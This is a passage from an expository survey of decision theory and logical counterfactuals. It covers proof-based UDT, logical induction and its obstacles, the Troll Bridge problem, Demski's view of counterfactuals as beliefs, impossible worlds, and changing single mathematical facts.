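Proof-based UDT achieves the same protection without a separate rule when it evaluates itself, that is, when A is the very procedure doing the evaluating. Soares and Fallenstein give an argument that they credit to Benson-Tilsen. Suppose PA could prove that the procedure does not return some action, say Med. By explosion, PA would also prove that Med leads to the best outcome. The procedure looks for the best outcome first, so it would find at least one action with such a proof and return it. There are two possibilities:

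- It returns Med. Then PA has proved something false, which we assume it never does.
- It returns another action that PA proves would lead to the best outcome. Since it really takes this action, it really gets the best outcome.

If PA can't rule out any action, there are no misleading proofs to find, and the procedure gets the best result that PA can prove is available. The one-line agent was different because returning Med as the answer did not change what that agent did.

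The agent's choice can depend on the order in which it searches for proofs. In the $5 and $10 case, an agent that first tries to prove that the $5 bill pays $5 and the $10 bill pays $0 will take the $5. If it first tries to prove that both bills pay the highest possible amount, it takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the agents in his model, starting with the best outcome for every action is the only order that guarantees the best choice in every problem.

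This result shows that an agent can reason about its own output by pure logic and still choose well, but the guarantee applies only to payoffs that PA can prove. Chance events often make such proofs impossible, and so can other agents that are searching for proofs. Limiting the length of the search causes another problem, because a misleading proof can leave out the environment and so be shorter than a genuine proof, which has to cover all the environment's complications.

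### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

An agent who can't prove how much utility each action would yield could instead use conditional probabilities to estimate her expected utility given that her program returns that action. This estimate is undefined for any action she is certain not to take.

Someone who hasn't finished the calculation still needs a way to assign a probability to each action. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) compares her beliefs to prices in a market. Her probability for a mathematical claim is the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems, which shows which traders were right.

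Suppose a share for "this program prints C" costs 40 cents and a share for "this program does not print C" costs 50 cents. A trader who buys both for 90 cents is guaranteed $1, even without knowing what the program does. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices don't leave such opportunities open for long. More exactly, no trading strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently can earn unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

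Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard. It learns to assign about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if there is no quick way to calculate the digit. It can also learn that a program's outputs always fall in a certain range, long before it could run the program on every input. In the limit, its beliefs are logically consistent. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but it fills a gap that Yudkowsky left when he put probabilities on the outputs of known computations.

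Logical induction doesn't say what to believe about outputs that a program never gives. Garrabrant and colleagues list giving sensible answers to counterpossible questions as an open goal, and they have no guarantee that a logical inductor's answers are reasonable.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how badly this can turn out with the $5 and $10 bills. The agent takes whichever bill has the higher expected payoff according to the market. One trader starts with most of the money, and no other trader has enough to move the price. This trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and less than $5 if it takes the $10. The market cancels and refunds a conditional bet if its condition turns out false. The agent takes the $5, so the trader's accurate bet is settled and the inaccurate one is refunded. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets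 next time.

The example shows that the definition of a logical inductor doesn't rule out taking the $5. It doesn't show that a typical inductor would do so, because it assumes an unusually rich and unhelpful trader. A reply to the essay adds that a modified inductor, which gives probability 1 to anything already proved, would handle these two bills correctly. That helps only when the agent can prove what each option pays, and probabilities were meant to make such proofs unnecessary.

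An agent could test its beliefs about actions it wouldn't otherwise take by choosing each option at random a small fraction of the time. Traders with inaccurate bets about those actions would then lose money. But choosing at random may be unacceptable if one of the options is disastrous, and it misleads the agent when somebody is predicting what it will do.

Suppose the agent can still take $5 or $10, but it also gets $100 if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows no more than the agent does, so neither can foresee the random choices. If the agent usually takes the $5, its total is $105. On the rare occasions when it takes the $10 at random, the predictor still expects the $5, and the total is $110. The agent learns that the $10 is better and switches to it. The predictor comes to expect this, so the agent's usual total falls to $10. A random choice of the $5 then pays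 only $5, so the agent has no reason to switch back.

The agent's data are accurate, but they are about random actions, not the deliberate ones it wanted to know about. For the same reason, an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an imitator ends up always defecting.

The same essay describes another obstacle for agents that are supposed to choose without first updating on what they know. People who have no secret sometimes refuse to answer a question, so that refusing won't give them away when they do have one. An agent could follow such a policy by returning to the beliefs she had before she knew whether there was a secret. This is easy if she started with a fixed set of probabilities and updated them on evidence. A logical inductor's beliefs don't have this structure, because much of what it learns comes from calculation, and nobody has found a suitable earlier state for it to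 return to.

### Troll Bridge

Nesov's rule and random exploration both stop an agent from being certain that it won't take an action. Troll Bridge, a problem Abram Demski has presented using results by Sam Eisenstat, shows that an agent without this certainty can still draw unreasonable conclusions about what would happen if it took the action.

An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. In the simplest version, the bad reason is that PA, the logic the agent uses, is inconsistent. The agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is worth more than staying.

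The agent can then reason as follows. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses anyway. The agent must also have proved a better payoff for crossing. PA has therefore proved two incompatible payoffs for an action the agent takes, so PA is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10, so the agent does not cross.

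Staying put is understandable here, since the agent acts only on proofs and a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency. But the agent stays put because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, which is much stranger, since crossing can't make arithmetic inconsistent.

The agent also chooses wrongly in the version with probabilities. This agent takes the action with the higher expected payoff, except that it immediately takes any action it gives probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that exception. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10. The agent is certain of whatever is provable, so it would prefer to stay. If it crossed anyway, it would be because of the exception, so the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing leads to −10.

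An agent that weighed the risk would cross if it thought the exception was unlikely to apply. This agent refuses to cross even if the explosion would lower its score by only a millionth of a point and crossing safely would raise it by 10. A logical inductor that explores at random may cross successfully many times, then stop crossing when it discovers the proof.

Demski compares the case to the smoking lesion. In both, an internal fault makes the agent more likely to perform an act and also causes the harm. The agent avoids the act because performing it would be a sign of the fault. Even if crossing really would be good evidence that the agent's reasoning had gone wrong, the agent shouldn't assume this fault while deciding whether to cross. A chess player has to work out where a move leads before judging it foolish. If she started by assuming that she must have gone mad to play it, she would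 reject good moves simply because she hadn't planned on them.

Troll Bridge is also a problem for attempts to tell genuine proofs from misleading ones by their length. Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that proof lengths could show which logical counterfactuals are true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* constructs an agent that takes a certain action if its theory is inconsistent, and gets 0 in that case. The conjecture implies that the agent would get 0 if it took the action, even though the theory is consistent.

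### Counterfactuals as beliefs in their own right

Demski later suggested that people have looked too hard for a single correct procedure. Probability theory requires only that a person's probabilities fit together, for example that her probabilities for rain and no rain tomorrow add up to 1. It doesn't determine how likely rain is. On Demski's account, an agent likewise has expectations about what each action would bring about, and a theory should specify which combinations of these expectations are rational.

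An agent's expectations about its actions must at least fit what happens. If the agent expects an action to pay $10 and then takes it, the result can prove the expectation wrong. This requirement is enough to block the Troll Bridge argument. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10. The agent doesn't have to change its separate expectation that crossing would go well, so it might still cross for a good reason, and the troll would then leave the bridge alone. The argument therefore no longer shows that such a proof would lead to the bad outcome.

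However, the minimal requirement also permits an agent to two-box forever. Suppose she plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, where the opaque box can hold $10 and the other box holds $1. If she takes only the opaque box and gets $10, she can conclude that taking both would have paid $11, and nothing she sees will contradict her, because she didn't take both. If she takes both next time and gets $1, she can conclude that taking only the opaque box would have paid nothing.

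Demski wants to rule this out. He argues that if what an agent expects she would get by taking an action differs from her conditional expectation given that action, somebody can offer her a set of bets that guarantees her a loss. He concludes that the two expectations should agree in real situations, as they do in EDT, but should be allowed to differ inside a hypothetical such as the supposed proof about the bridge. He hasn't yet constructed a theory that does both.

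Causal decision theorists will reject the requirement of agreement, since their whole view is based on the difference between the two expectations, but they would then have to find a fault in the betting argument. FDT supporters have a reason to hesitate too. Someone who has received the letter about termites has a much better conditional expectation if she pays, so agreement alone would lead her to pay. Demski treats such cases as a separate problem about how an agent should use her observations. His proposal may well explain how an agent could avoid absurd hypotheticals, but it doesn't yet provide the hypotheticals FDT needs.

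### Impossible worlds

Philosophers had been debating counterpossibles for other reasons. Timothy Williamson defends the traditional view that they are all trivially true. Daniel Nolan proposed an alternative in 1997 using impossible worlds, which a reply to Betting on the Laws later used too. On this view, a counterpossible is true if its second part holds in the nearest impossible worlds where its first part holds. A statement can be true in one of these worlds without all its logical consequences being true there, so a contradiction doesn't make every statement true.

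Someone who takes this view doesn't have to give up classical logic for reasoning about the actual world. In 2022, Rohan French, Patrick Girard and David Ripley developed theories that keep classical logic without making every counterpossible true. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) draws on their work and on Lewis and Nolan.

Another option is a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. It would typically reject the last step of the argument about the $1,000,000, which inferred Q from "either P or Q" and "not P". But a weaker logic only removes bad conclusions, and the agent also needs a reason to accept good ones, such as "if my program returned 'defect', my twin would defect".

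Impossible worlds could supply the reason if we knew which ones were nearest. In impossible worlds A and B, the twins' program returns "defect" and both machines run it correctly. Both machines defect in A, but only the first defects in B. B contains an extra breakdown, because the second machine runs the program correctly but doesn't do what it returns. We could therefore plausibly count A as nearer, which would make cooperation the better choice.

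Cases where the predictor has only a rough model of the agent are much harder. Suppose the agent's program takes a million steps, and a predictor works through the first half of them and then guesses the result. For the program to return something else, at least one step has to go differently. If the last step is the one that differs in the nearest impossible world, the predictor's half of the calculation stays the same and so does the prediction, and the agent should take both boxes. If an early step differs instead, the prediction might change too, and she might do better taking only one. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic an algorithm would violate by returning the wrong output, and how that would affect other algorithms. Appealing to the nearest impossible world doesn't answer their question, because deciding which world is nearest raises the same question again.

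Nolan considered a principle that every possible world is nearer than any impossible one. It leaves ordinary counterfactuals unchanged, but it doesn't help to rank the impossible worlds among themselves. To guide choice, this approach would need a way to rank them that we could apply before knowing which decision the ranking favoured.

### Changing one mathematical fact

Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley developed a more concrete method to explain how mathematics can account for physical facts. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 years. A common explanation is that 13 is prime, so the cicadas rarely coincide with predators with shorter cycles. This seems to imply that if 13 had not been prime, a 13-year cycle would have protected them less well.

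To assess such a claim, one changes the mathematical fact in question, for example by altering multiplication so that 2 × 6 equals 13, and holds as much of the rest of mathematics fixed as possible without contradiction. One then traces the effects of the change into the physical world, keeping the connection between the numbers and the cicadas' years unchanged.

The method resembles an intervention on an algorithm node. An agent could change what her program's function returns on one input, keep its other outputs fixed, and work out what every machine computing that function would do. This also suggests that the change needn't make all payoffs equal, because the agent doesn't keep the laws of arithmetic that would let her derive 1 = 0 from it.

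When we suppose that a false claim about an algorithm's output is true, we have to give up other true claims to stay consistent, and we can usually choose which ones. Suppose 6288 + 1048 were 3159. If we keep the rule that the order of addition doesn't matter, then 1048 + 6288 must also be 3159. If we keep 1048 + 6288 = 7336, we have to give up the rule. The choice determines what a calculator would show, under this supposition, if someone used it to add the numbers in the opposite order.

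The twins face this choice when their programs are written in different languages but compute the same function. When one twin supposes that her program returns a different output, she can hold fixed either the other program's output or the fact that the two programs always agree. She defects if she holds the other output fixed and cooperates if she holds the agreement fixed.

When explaining cicadas, it may be enough to hold fixed whatever makes the explanation clear. An agent needs a rule for what to hold fixed, because her payoff depends on the answer. She could hold fixed any agreement between programs that she can prove without working out either one's output. For example, a proof that translation never changes a program's output shows that a program and its translation agree. This rule would cover the translated twin, but not the predictor who stops halfway, whose guess agrees with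 her output only some of the time.
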